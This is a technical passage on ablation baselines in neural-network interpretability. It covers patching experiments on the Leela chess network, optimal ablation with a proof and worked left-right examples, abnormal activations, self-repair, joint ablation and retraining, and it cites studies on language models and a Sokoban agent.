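He then extended the experiment to lines of five and seven moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had some effect in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. The effect for the third move followed the same order, strongest in 112, weaker in 123 and weakest in 122.

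In Cruz's explanation, the effect of a future move depends on the two moves before it. The effect is strongest when those two moves share a landing square and the future move goes elsewhere, and weakest when the future move lands where the opponent has just moved. Because this holds for both the third and the fifth move, he suggests that Leela applies similar mechanisms at different depths. By zeroing entries of L12H12, he found that this head carries information directly from the fifth-move square to the first-move square in puzzles of the 11223 type.

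The evidence for the seventh move is thin. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, with looser limits on the weak network, and found small effects that only partly fit his ordering. He thinks the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. He may be right, but the donors could also explain part of the decline, because the procedure selects them for making the first move bad. If the changed piece already makes the third move fail, the two boards may differ very little on the seventh-move square, and patching that square would have little effect however far ahead Leela looked. A fairer test of depth would use donors in which the line fails only at the seventh move.

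### When a patch makes Leela choose the other line

The content an ablation inserts is usually a nuisance, but in one of Cruz's experiments it is part of the evidence. He looked for puzzles in which Leela gives substantial probability to two lines, A and B. Each first move had to have a probability of at least 30%, and each continuation at least 70% once the earlier moves had been played. Neither line could end in mate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. About 600 of roughly 4 million puzzles qualified.

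The donors had to meet the usual conditions for both lines, so that on the changed board Leela was unlikely to play the first move of either A or B. Cruz then patched squares belonging to one line and measured the odds of both first moves. Patching the first-move square of either line consistently made Leela more likely to play the other. Patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A too, so information about that later move influenced the choice of first move.

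The patch seems to bring in the information that B no longer works. General damage would not explain this result, because it should hurt both lines, and the patch cannot have brought in a preference for A, because the donor position also gives A a low probability. The later layers use the information against B's first move but not against A, so they must treat the activation on that square as information about line B in particular.

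However, the increase for A is not separate evidence, because probabilities sum to one and lowering B's score therefore raises A's probability. If both moves have 45% and a patch halves B's weight, A rises to 58% with its own score unchanged. Leela could score each first move in light of its own continuation and compare the moves only in the final softmax. Cruz's ablations of L12H12 are consistent with this, as the head seemed to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, with little passing between lines.

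The effects also vary across the four puzzle types that Cruz plots, which contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. Patching the third-move square helped the other line in some types but not all. In half to two-thirds of the puzzles, Leela already noticeably preferred one of the lines, which may have reduced the measured changes.

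## Replacing activations with an optimized constant, and a worked comparison

An activation resampled from another position carries details of that position, and a mean activation can be a value that later layers handle badly. Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to measure how well a network could have done without a component, so it replaces the component's activation with the constant that damages the network's output least.

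### Definition and proof

For any constant a, let g(a) be the expected loss of the ablated network:

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))], for X from D.

As before, M(X) is the output of the intact network and M(X, a) is its output with the component set to a. The optimal constant c is the value of a that minimizes g.

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the constant c. Let R be any such replacement, either fixed (zero or the mean) or random (a donor's activation). Because R is independent of X, the inputs keep their usual distribution when R takes the value r, so the expected loss is g(r), which is at least g(c). Averaging over the values of R gives E[g(R)] ≥ g(c).

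The proof doesn't cover counterfactual patching, where the donor depends on the input. It also compares replacements on only one loss and one distribution of inputs, so a constant fitted to reproduce Leela's probabilities could do worse than the mean on log-odds reduction or on a different collection of puzzles.

### Finding the constant

There is no general formula for c, so Li and Janson search for it with gradient descent:

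1. Set c to the component's mean activation over the reference set.
2. Draw a batch of inputs and run each one through the intact network and the ablated network.
3. Compute the average loss between the two outputs and its gradient with respect to c. All the network's weights stay fixed.
4. Move c a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat from step 2 with a new batch.

The tests on circuits used 10,000 batches. The search for the best constant can stop at one that is only locally optimal. Any constant it finds still gives an upper limit on the smallest possible damage, so an incomplete search leads us to underestimate the other methods' excess damage.

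Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, points out that setting a unit to a constant is equivalent to deleting the unit and adjusting the next layer's bias, as long as that layer starts with a matrix multiplication. Searching for c therefore means training one bias of a slightly smaller network. This requires very little training, though mean ablation and zero ablation require less.

The mean is already optimal in one simple case. If the output is a linear function of the activation, with coefficients that don't depend on the activation, and the loss is squared error, then the search has nothing to improve. Asiaee also derives an approximation for small changes in a single number:

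c ≈ (Σ hᵢaᵢ − Σ gᵢ) / Σ hᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation on input i, gᵢ is the slope of the loss at that activation, and hᵢ is its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. If the loss measures distance from the intact output, the slopes are zero, because the intact activation already gives the lowest loss. The formula then reduces to an average of the activations weighted by curvature, which gives more weight to inputs where a change would raise the loss more. For example, if four positions have an activation of 1 and curvature 1, and a fifth has an activation of 3 and curvature 4, the plain mean is 1.4, but the weighted mean is (4 + 12)/(4 + 4) = 2. The approximation is unreliable when the replacement is far from the original values, as it often is in ablation.

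The researcher also has to decide how many constants to fit. When Li and Janson ablated single components of a language model, they fitted a separate constant for each word position, with the late positions pooled. For circuits, they used one constant per component at all positions. In Leela, the researcher could similarly fit 768 numbers shared by all squares in a layer, or 768 for each square, which is 64 × 768 = 49,152 for the whole layer.

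In Leela, the third move lands on a different square in each puzzle, and a researcher might fit one constant to replace the activation on whichever square that is. Because a winning continuation always lands on that square, gradient descent could find a vector that later layers respond to as a sign that a strong move lands there. Inserting it would give the network part of the answer, since the vector's location depends on the puzzle even though its value is fixed. Fitting the constant on randomly chosen squares and then using it on the third-move square would avoid most of this problem.

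### Tests on language models

The main test, which Li and Janson presented at NeurIPS in 2024, used GPT-2-small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences about two people with the right name. Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers separately and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output.

| Replacement | Average loss added | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
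|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant is proven to beat zero, the mean and resampling, so the comparison only adds the size of the difference, which is large. For the median component, using the optimal constant instead of zero avoided about eight-ninths of the damage without giving the model any information about the sentence.

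Counterfactual patching and optimal ablation give similar results for the median component, but the average damage from patching is more than eight times as high. A few components must account for most of that difference. These components probably carry the names, since the donor sentences contain different names and patching pushes the model toward those names. The high rank correlation between the two methods is reassuring but doesn't validate either, because nobody knows each component's true importance.

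Li and Janson also searched for circuits that could reproduce the model's behavior on the same task. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model, replacing the rest with optimal constants gave 32% less loss than counterfactual patching, 62% less than using means and 88% less than resampling. They acknowledge that the constants might activate mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant copies of a mechanism would waste capacity. That argument is weaker for Leela, where L13H3 partly backs up L12H12.

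Later tests are less favorable to optimal constants. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with different replacements. Its score measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, and zero is best. On the name task in GPT-2-small, circuits found with optimal constants scored 0.30, those found with means scored 0.29, and those found with counterfactual patching scored 0.03. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the scores were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.07, respectively.

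The comparison favors counterfactual patching, because Mueller and colleagues also used it to score every circuit. For one model with a known circuit, they could check directly whether each method ranked the right connections highest. On that test, where 1 is perfect, mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual patching 0.73. They also used a faster version of optimal ablation, fitting the constants beforehand rather than together with the circuit, because the full method takes too long on large models. The full method shouldn't take too long on Leela, which is about the size of GPT-2-small.

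*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, from September 2026, describes a test that fit all the constants together. This brought the answers of some circuits that complete Python documentation closer to the full model's, but large disagreements remained on the name task. A circuit with a low average KL divergence could still make different mistakes from the model. In chess, a constant might likewise preserve Leela's average probabilities while changing which puzzles it gets wrong.

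Other researchers have been slow to adopt optimal ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists it as an option but repeats its zero-ablation experiments only with mean ablation, and *Thinking Sparks!* leaves it for future work. No published study of a chess or Sokoban network appears to have used it, so its value for planning research has to be judged from language models and from examples simple enough to work out by hand.

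### A component that holds "left" or "right"

Suppose a component holds 1 when the network's plan starts with a move to the left and 3 when it starts with a move to the right. Plans start left in 80% of positions, and the planned move is always correct. The probability that the network plays left depends only on this component's activation:

| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

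The rest of the probability goes to right, and no activation gives left more than 0.9. The score is the average probability of the correct move, which is 0.9 for the intact network.

If a replacement makes the network play left with probability q, the correct move has probability q in the 80% of positions where the plan starts left and 1 − q in the other 20%. The score is therefore 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

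| Replacement | q | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Mean, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Random donor | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, on average | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644 | 0.256 |
| Best constant, 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 | 0.16 |

All four replacements remove the same information, but zero ablation causes a drop more than three times as large as the best constant does. The drop is larger because zero happens to bias the network toward choosing right, which is usually wrong. A researcher who used only zero ablation would greatly overstate the effect of removing the plan information.

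The best constant gets its score by making the network go left every time. No constant can do better, because a constant carries no information about the plan, so 0.74 is a correct answer to Li and Janson's question. But this score doesn't mean that the network barely uses the component.

### When the constant supplies a default plan

The mistake becomes easier to make as one plan becomes more common. If 95% of plans start left, the best constant is still 1, and the score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, a drop of only 0.04 that many researchers would treat as negligible. But in positions where the plan starts right, the probability of the correct move falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

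The component does the same job in both versions of the example, and only the mix of positions differs. Whenever left plans are the majority, the drop is 0.8 times the share of right plans, so the average depends as much on how rare those plans are as on the network. Similarly, a constant that represented "the opponent recaptures" could do little damage on average over Leela's filtered puzzles and still ruin its play in the 17% where the reply lands on a different square.

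Separate results for each type of plan reveal the problem at once. These are the figures for the 80% version:

| Replacement | Correct move when the plan is left | Correct move when the plan is right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Zero | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Random donor | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Best constant | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last column also gives the score when the two plans are equally common, because the average of q and 1 − q is 0.5 for any q. (With equal shares the mean would be 2 rather than 1.4, but the result is the same.) So in a balanced set, all the replacements show that the network can't distinguish the plans. Their scores differ in the unbalanced set because each replacement gives the network a different default, and some defaults suit the positions better.

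Real games have more than two moves, so a replacement that disrupts the network might shift probability to a third move that is never correct. The balanced score would then fall below 0.5. Balancing the plan types removes the advantage of a default move that happens to be correct, but the score can still reveal this kind of damage.

### A different loss gives a different optimum

In the balanced example, average probability is the same for a network that puts 0.5 on each move and one that puts 0.9 on left every time. Log loss is higher for the second network. It is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct move, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

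With equal shares, the average log loss is −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q). Its minimum is ln 2, or about 0.69, at q = 0.5. Setting the component to either of its normal values, 1 or 3, gives a loss of 1.20. The best constant therefore makes the network play left half the time, and in this example the component never takes such a value on a normal input.

If the output changes smoothly with the activation, at least two constants would work. The probability of left rises from 0.2 to 0.9 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, so it passes through 0.5 in that range, and it does so again between 1.4 and 3. Both constants give the same loss, and neither is a value the network normally produces. A component with 768 numbers has far more room for unusual solutions, and the definition doesn't require the search to stay near activations that normal inputs produce.

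Going back to the version with 80% left plans, log loss also changes the order of the other methods:

| Replacement | Average probability of the correct move | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Zero | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Random donor | 0.644 | 0.81 |
| Best constant for the measure in the column | 0.74 (q = 0.9) | 0.50 (q = 0.8) |

Resampling from a random donor gives the correct move a higher average probability than mean ablation does, but it also gives a worse log loss. The donor has the opposite plan in 32% of cases, where the correct move gets a probability of only 0.1, and log loss rises steeply at low probabilities. Two researchers could therefore study the same component in the same positions and disagree about which baseline is less disruptive simply because they used different scores.

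The optimal constant depends on the loss, and Li and Janson's choice, KL divergence from the intact output, leads to yet another constant. The intact network plays left with probability 0.9 in 80% of positions and 0.1 in the rest, an average of 0.74, and the KL divergence is lowest when q equals that average. With this constant, the average probability of the correct move is 0.644, the same as with a random donor.

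### Fitting and testing on separate positions

A constant fitted and tested on the same positions will look less damaging than it is, because the fit can depend on accidents of the sample. If a set of puzzles happens to contain many winning captures on h7, gradient descent may find a vector that raises the scores of those captures. The risk grows with the number of values to fit. A full set for one layer has 49,152 values, more than twice the number of Leela's filtered puzzles. Cruz's four types of puzzle with two competing lines contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each, too few to fit even one vector of 768 values safely.

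When Li and Janson studied how a language model recalls facts, they fitted a constant on 60% of their prompts and tested it on the other 40%. Reporting the loss on both parts is useful because the two losses give a low and a high estimate of the loss of the best possible constant. The fitting loss is on average too low if the search finds the true minimum on the fitting set, and the test loss is on average too high because no constant can beat the real optimum. A wide gap between the two means that the sample is too small for the number of values being fitted.

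The split has to keep related positions together. Two steps from one Sokoban level share the same walls and usually much of the same plan, so the researcher should divide the data by level. Puzzles from the same chess game should likewise stay on the same side of the split. Sokoban researchers have plenty of levels to divide. Taufeeque and colleagues report that DRC(3,3) was trained on 900,000 levels.

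A simpler method avoids both gradient descent and unfamiliar values. The researcher collects, say, 200 activations that the component produces on normal inputs, tries each as a constant on the fitting positions, and keeps the best. The best of the 200 can't do worse on those positions than a random draw from the same 200, as in resampling. In the left-right example it would choose 1. The chosen value can still conflict with the rest of the board or act as a default plan.

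### Testing what kind of information matters

Li and Janson describe two extensions that suit planning studies better than removing a whole component. One keeps part of the activation and replaces the rest with a constant. Suppose a probe reads the planned move from one direction in a 768-number activation. The researcher can keep the activation's value along that direction and fit a constant for everything else. If the network still plays well, that direction contains nearly everything the later layers need from the activation. This is a stronger result than showing that the probe predicts the move, because a probe can read information that the network never uses.

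The other extension fits several constants and uses whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. It tests whether the component only sorts inputs into a few classes. In the left-right example, the constants 1 and 3 restore the full score of 0.9, as expected if the component only distinguishes two plans. Choosing the constant for each position brings back information about that position, so this is no longer a removal. Adding more constants will also lower the loss on the fitting set even if the component has no distinct classes, so a convincing result needs few constants and a test on new positions. The researcher should also check that the constants correspond to recognizable plans.

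### Constants in a middle-layer readout

Fitted constants provide another way to read a middle layer. Sandmann and colleagues read Leela's middle layers by setting the outputs of all later sublayers to zero. In a language model, Li and Janson replaced only the later attention outputs at the last word with fitted constants and kept the later feed-forward sublayers running. Information from other words can reach that position only through attention, so this readout tests whether the last word's activation already contains enough information to produce the answer.

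In GPT-2-XL, a larger version of the model, this readout's loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35. The tuned lens, which Sandmann and colleagues rejected for Leela, never reached a loss that low. Fitted constants share the tuned lens's main drawback, because they are also optimized to agree with the final output, but they have far fewer parameters. Some disagreements between the middle layers and the final output remained after fitting. When prompts contained false examples, the best middle layer was often more accurate than the final output, and this advantage was larger with the fitted constants than with the tuned lens on 11 of 15 datasets.

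Optimal ablation in Leela would replace the later attention outputs on all 64 squares with optimized constants. This would show how many solutions to the forgotten puzzles survive when the later layers receive something less arbitrary than zeros. A solution that disappeared would be harder to interpret, because the constants might contain the network's usual preference for safe moves, which could override the solution even if the middle layer had found it.

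### Imitation or return in an episodic game

A chess puzzle usually tests one decision, but a Sokoban level takes dozens of moves, so the researcher has to decide what the constant should preserve over the whole episode. The constant can be optimized for imitation, which keeps the ablated network's move probabilities close to the original's, or for return, the total reward the agent collects with the ablated network. Return may seem the natural choice because DRC(3,3) was trained by reinforcement learning, over two billion steps, without a set of correct moves to copy.

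Imitation loss can overstate or understate an ablation's effect on return. If a box has two equally good routes to its target, an ablation that switches the route leaves return unchanged but produces a large imitation loss. Now suppose an ablation raises the chance of a fatal push from 1% to 3% at each of 30 steps. The KL divergence is only about 0.009 per step, but the chance of avoiding every fatal push falls from 74% to 40%.

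For language models, Li and Janson prefer matching the original predictions to matching the correct labels, partly because a full set of probabilities contains more information than a single correct answer. They also worry that a model may do slightly worse on one task as a result of doing better on others. A search that rewards only success on that task could then find an ablated model that outperforms the original but leaves out a mechanism the original uses. An imitation loss can't reward outperforming the original, since no ablated model can match the original's predictions better than the original does.

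This could easily happen in both games. DRC(3,3) solves more levels when it gets extra thinking time, so a constant that made the agent walk in circles before its first push might raise the solve rate. In Leela, a constant fitted to choose the winning move might act like Sandmann and colleagues' added vector and make the network give less weight to threats. The ablated component would then appear useless or even harmful, although it shapes nearly every move.

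Imitation also has a weakness, which Li and Janson illustrate with a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise. If the noise changes the predictions without making them better or worse, a component that only produces noise will count as important. In a planning study, that might be a component that only breaks ties between equally good routes.

Imitation is a better target than return for a claim about how the network chooses its moves, and it is easier to optimize. The researcher can feed the ablated network the boards from an intact run and compute exact gradients through its memory. Gradients can't pass through the game that determines return, so optimizing return relies on noisy estimates from many episodes. After fitting the constant, the researcher should still let the ablated agent play new levels and report the solve rate alongside the imitation loss.

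Optimizing the constant for return is the better way to test a claim that the network can't solve levels without a component. If a thorough search for the constant with the highest return still leaves most levels unsolved, the failures can't be due to a poor choice of constant. This is a harder test of the planning claim than zero or mean ablation.

The earlier proof does not apply when the replacement is redrawn at every step of an episode, because the agent has to make all its decisions with the same constant. Suppose a level requires one move up and then one move right, and the episode ends after two moves. The network always plays up with the component at 1 and always plays right with it at 3. No constant makes it do both, so none solves the level, but drawing 1 or 3 at random before each move solves it a quarter of the time. The proof still holds if the researcher draws one replacement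 and keeps it for the whole episode. If the replacement changes at every step, the fair comparison is with the best fixed sequence of values, which in this example is 1 followed by 3.

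## Checking for abnormal states and reading results that disagree

No baseline rules out an abnormal state. An optimized constant may be a value the component never produces, and a donor's activation may be inconsistent with the rest of the board. A researcher who finds that an ablation hurts play therefore still has to check how abnormal the network's state was and whether that caused the damage. The checks can start with the replaced activation, then move to the later layers and finally to the network's play.

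### Distance from normal activations

The quickest check compares the lengths of the original activation, the replacement and the difference between them. Because Leela rescales its running total after every sublayer, a replacement much shorter than the original gives everything else in the total more weight.

The researcher can then measure how close the replacement is to activations from normal runs. One way is to divide the replacement's distance from the nearest normal activation by the typical distance between a normal activation and its nearest neighbor. A ratio near 1 is unremarkable, while a ratio of 5 puts the replacement well outside the usual range.

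A donor's activation always passes this test, because the component produced it on some input. The measurement should therefore also cover everything the next layer reads, which in Leela means the activations on all 64 squares together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example of what can go wrong. Suppose a component produces pairs of numbers that always lie within distance 1 of the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both normal pairs, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin even though each number is normal on its own. They proved that mixing can leave the normal range in this way unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

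They also measured three common interventions: adding the difference between two average activations, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned part of an activation between inputs. For each, they measured how far the altered activations as a group were from normal ones, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into the other. All three gave larger distances than a comparison of normal activations with themselves. The three don't include zero or mean ablation, but the same measurement would work for both.

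Distance is an unreliable measure of disruption because a large change may have no effect on later layers, while a small change in a particular direction may disrupt them.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call an abnormal activation harmless if later steps respond as they would to a normal one. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers. Raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 may produce a pair that never occurs in normal runs, but the sum stays the same. In general, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding v to the input makes no difference when Wv = 0. A later layer might also use only a number's sign, so an abnormal size would have no effect.

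Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect Leela's move probabilities can still alter an intermediate layer, which would matter to a researcher describing that layer.

The harmful kind, which they call pernicious, switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant type. Their example is a tiny network that takes four numbers, computes three units from them and adds the results. A positive total means class A. On normal inputs, the total is 0.25 or 0.5 for class A and 0 for class B, and the third unit is always inactive.

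Adding the difference between the class averages to the two class B activations changed the totals to 0.5 and 0.25. The network then answered A, with totals it also gives on normal class A inputs. But all of the 0.5 came from the third unit. Someone looking only at the output would wrongly conclude that the intervention had used the network's normal way of recognizing A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by normal class A activations. In the example, the network then stops answering A, which they take as confirmation that the abnormal state caused the effect. The numbers don't fully support this, because both altered activations move to the class A average, and the network gives that average a total of 0 even though it is halfway between two activations it classifies as A. The effect also disappears in the case where the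 third unit never switched on. The correction can therefore remove a legitimate effect, for the same reason that mean ablation can do damage.

The example is more useful as a reason to extend the distance check to every later layer and to list any units that are active in ablated runs but never in normal ones. One such unit could matter a great deal while barely changing the average distance for its layer. The extended check still can't detect spoofing that keeps the network within its normal range, as with the bishop that guards h4.

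Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty that pulls altered activations toward the average of normal ones with the same intended content. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without making the intervention less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007. Interventions with a smaller distance also worked better on classes left out of the fitting, where distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This is good evidence that divergence harms accuracy, though only in a very simple setting. They acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless, and that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways.

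### Same-plan donors and simpler skills

If a component carries only the plan, replacing its activation with one from a same-plan donor should do little harm. This check works best when the researcher matches same-plan and different-plan donors for how much they change the activation. Otherwise, the same-plan donor may do less harm simply because its activation is more similar to the original. Even a well-matched same-plan donor can do harm by creating an abnormal mixture, like the pair (1, 1) above.

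The ablation should also spare skills that need no look-ahead, which the researcher can test on easy chess positions and one-push Sokoban levels.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows why a comparison with random components also needs this check. The study extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and mix. But with one of the two circuit-finding methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Similarly, removing an attention head from a chess model could do far more harm than removing a random head, even if that head has no special connection with planning.

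Good performance on easy positions doesn't rule out abnormal processing. Grant and colleagues gave their small network an additional number that represents context. After the intervention, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and a third class when it is above 0.75. In a normal run, it would not give the third class for any value up to 1. They call this a dormant change because it appears only in some contexts. A researcher who tests only a few kinds of easy position could miss such a change.

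### Moving gradually and restoring activations

The researcher can replace an activation a with a baseline b gradually, by using (1 − λ)a + λb and raising λ from 0 to 1. At each step, the researcher records how much performance has dropped and how far later activations are from normal. If the right move loses probability while later activations are still within their normal range, an abnormal state is unlikely to be the cause. If nothing changes until λ reaches, say, 0.8, and play then collapses just as previously inactive units switch on, the baseline itself may be the cause.

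A sudden drop can also be legitimate. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, their response changes abruptly when its sign flips. The path from a to b can also pass through abnormal values even when both ends are normal, as could happen between "left" and "right" in the earlier example.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of one intervention, with the dose depending on the replacement value. Two baselines may therefore give different estimates of a component's importance simply because one changes the component more.

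The remaining check restores an original activation downstream of the ablation. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, a researcher could ablate h4 after layer 10, then restore the original output of L12H12 at g6. If the log odds fall by 2 with the ablation alone but by only 0.5 with the head restored, restoring the head reverses three-quarters of the effect. The researcher could restore other heads in the same layer as a control.

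Recovery shows where the damage passes, but not whether the ablation removed information or introduced false information. Both kinds of damage could pass through L12H12, and restoring its output would repair both. The researcher also has to restore as little as possible, because restoring all 64 squares after a later layer guarantees full recovery: nothing that follows can differ from the original run. A failure to recover is also ambiguous, since the restored activation may be incompatible with the rest of the ablated run.

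### Self-repair

An abnormal state can make a component seem more important than it is, while self-repair can make it seem unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

One study compared two measures of a layer's contribution. The direct effect is the change in the answer's score when the layer's output changes and every other component keeps its original output. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers, as in an ordinary ablation. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because losing one layer might also disrupt others, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

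The researchers replaced each layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and the results varied quite a lot. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more than usual to the model's original answer. Some late feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected teaches networks to repair themselves.

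Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also used resample ablation, but on single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

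Part of the repair came from normalization. Removing a head usually makes the running total smaller, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number, which scales up what is left. Suppose the right answer's score is 10, including 0.5 from the head. If the remaining 9.5 grows by 2%, it becomes 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this scaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one head, on the words where that head mattered most, the scaling increased the remaining scores in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the right answer's score even where the head had supported that answer. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factors at their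 original values. Leela normalizes after each of its 30 sublayers, so similar scaling could occur many times in one run.

### Repair that was there all along

Apparent repair can also come from components that oppose the ablated one in normal runs. Suppose one head adds 1 to a move's score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Compared with the head's direct effect of 1, this looks like 70% self-repair. But the head's net effect in normal runs was only 0.3, so the ablation measured it correctly. This differs from a backup that takes over only when the main component fails.

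Recent work suggests that such opposition is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total in seven families of language models, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five families, neighboring layers partly reversed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their contributions. (A value of −1 means opposite directions, and 0 means unrelated ones.) Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. These corrections happen in normal runs, so after an ablation, the next layer may seem to compensate when it only has less to correct.

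*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reaches a similar conclusion about individual attention heads in the task of completing a sentence with the right name. All seven heads that responded to the dose as the paper predicted were already opposing other components in the intact model.

These results may not carry over to chess. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or the Phi models, and they cite work on image transformers in which layers mostly reinforce each other. A researcher can tell which kind of repair Leela has by recording each later component's contribution before and after an ablation. A counterweight's contribution starts negative and moves toward zero, while a backup's starts near zero and becomes positive.

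### Ablating several components together

The usual response to a suspected backup is to ablate both components and calculate

interaction = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B),

where Δ is the damage from each ablation. In the earlier example of two heads that both carry the mate on h4, removing one might cost nothing and removing both might reduce the log odds by 3. The interaction is then 3. If the heads do unrelated jobs, it should be close to zero. Cutting L13H3 along with L12H12 in the forgotten puzzles was a test of this kind.

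Testing every pair of Leela's 360 heads would take 64,620 ablations per puzzle. Keeping the main head ablated and testing the others one at a time takes only 359. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applied this idea to GPT-2-small, where earlier research had identified three main heads for the name task and eight backups. The study ranked the 141 heads other than the main three by importance. In the intact model, a backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. When the study ranked heads by how much their importance grew after removing the main heads, a backup outranked a non-backup head 94% of the time.

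Joint ablation pushes the network further from its normal state than ablating a single component does. Two heads might have a large interaction because they back each other up, or because the network can tolerate one abnormal input but not two. The control is to remove the main head together with random heads whose individual effects were as small as the suspected backup's. With resample ablation, both activations should also come from the same donor, since heads that back each other up would normally agree.

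Even a careful joint ablation of two heads can miss a third copy of the information, so a null result is limited evidence that the network doesn't use it.

### Retraining without the component

Retraining the network with the component missing would avoid many of these problems, because the rest of the network could learn to treat the baseline as uninformative. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with input pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They replaced a randomly chosen 90% of each image's pixels with the average color and trained new networks on the altered images. These networks still classified 63.53% of test images correctly, compared with 76.68% for networks trained on intact images.

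Most of the removed pixels were therefore unnecessary for learning the task. If an existing network does far worse without the same pixels, much of its failure may come from unfamiliar images. Hooker and colleagues also showed this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. When they removed the uninformative inputs first, accuracy fell fairly quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs and started on the informative ones.

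In a planning study, though, retraining tests whether a network can learn to play well without the component, not whether the original network uses it. If someone disabled the 59 path channels in the Sokoban network and retrained it, it might well learn to keep its plans in the other 37, so good play afterwards would not show where the original network kept its plans. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one. Retraining still suits their purpose, which was to compare ways of ranking input features, because the photographs stay the same whichever network classifies them.

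Retraining is more useful for claims about what a task requires. If several networks trained without memory between moves all fail on long Sokoban levels, this suggests those levels require memory, at least for networks of that size trained in that way.

### Does changing the baseline change the result?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and the findings largely held. The study calculated the means separately for each word position, using altered versions of each task's prompts. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks. For neuron circuits, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80, depending on how the study found them.

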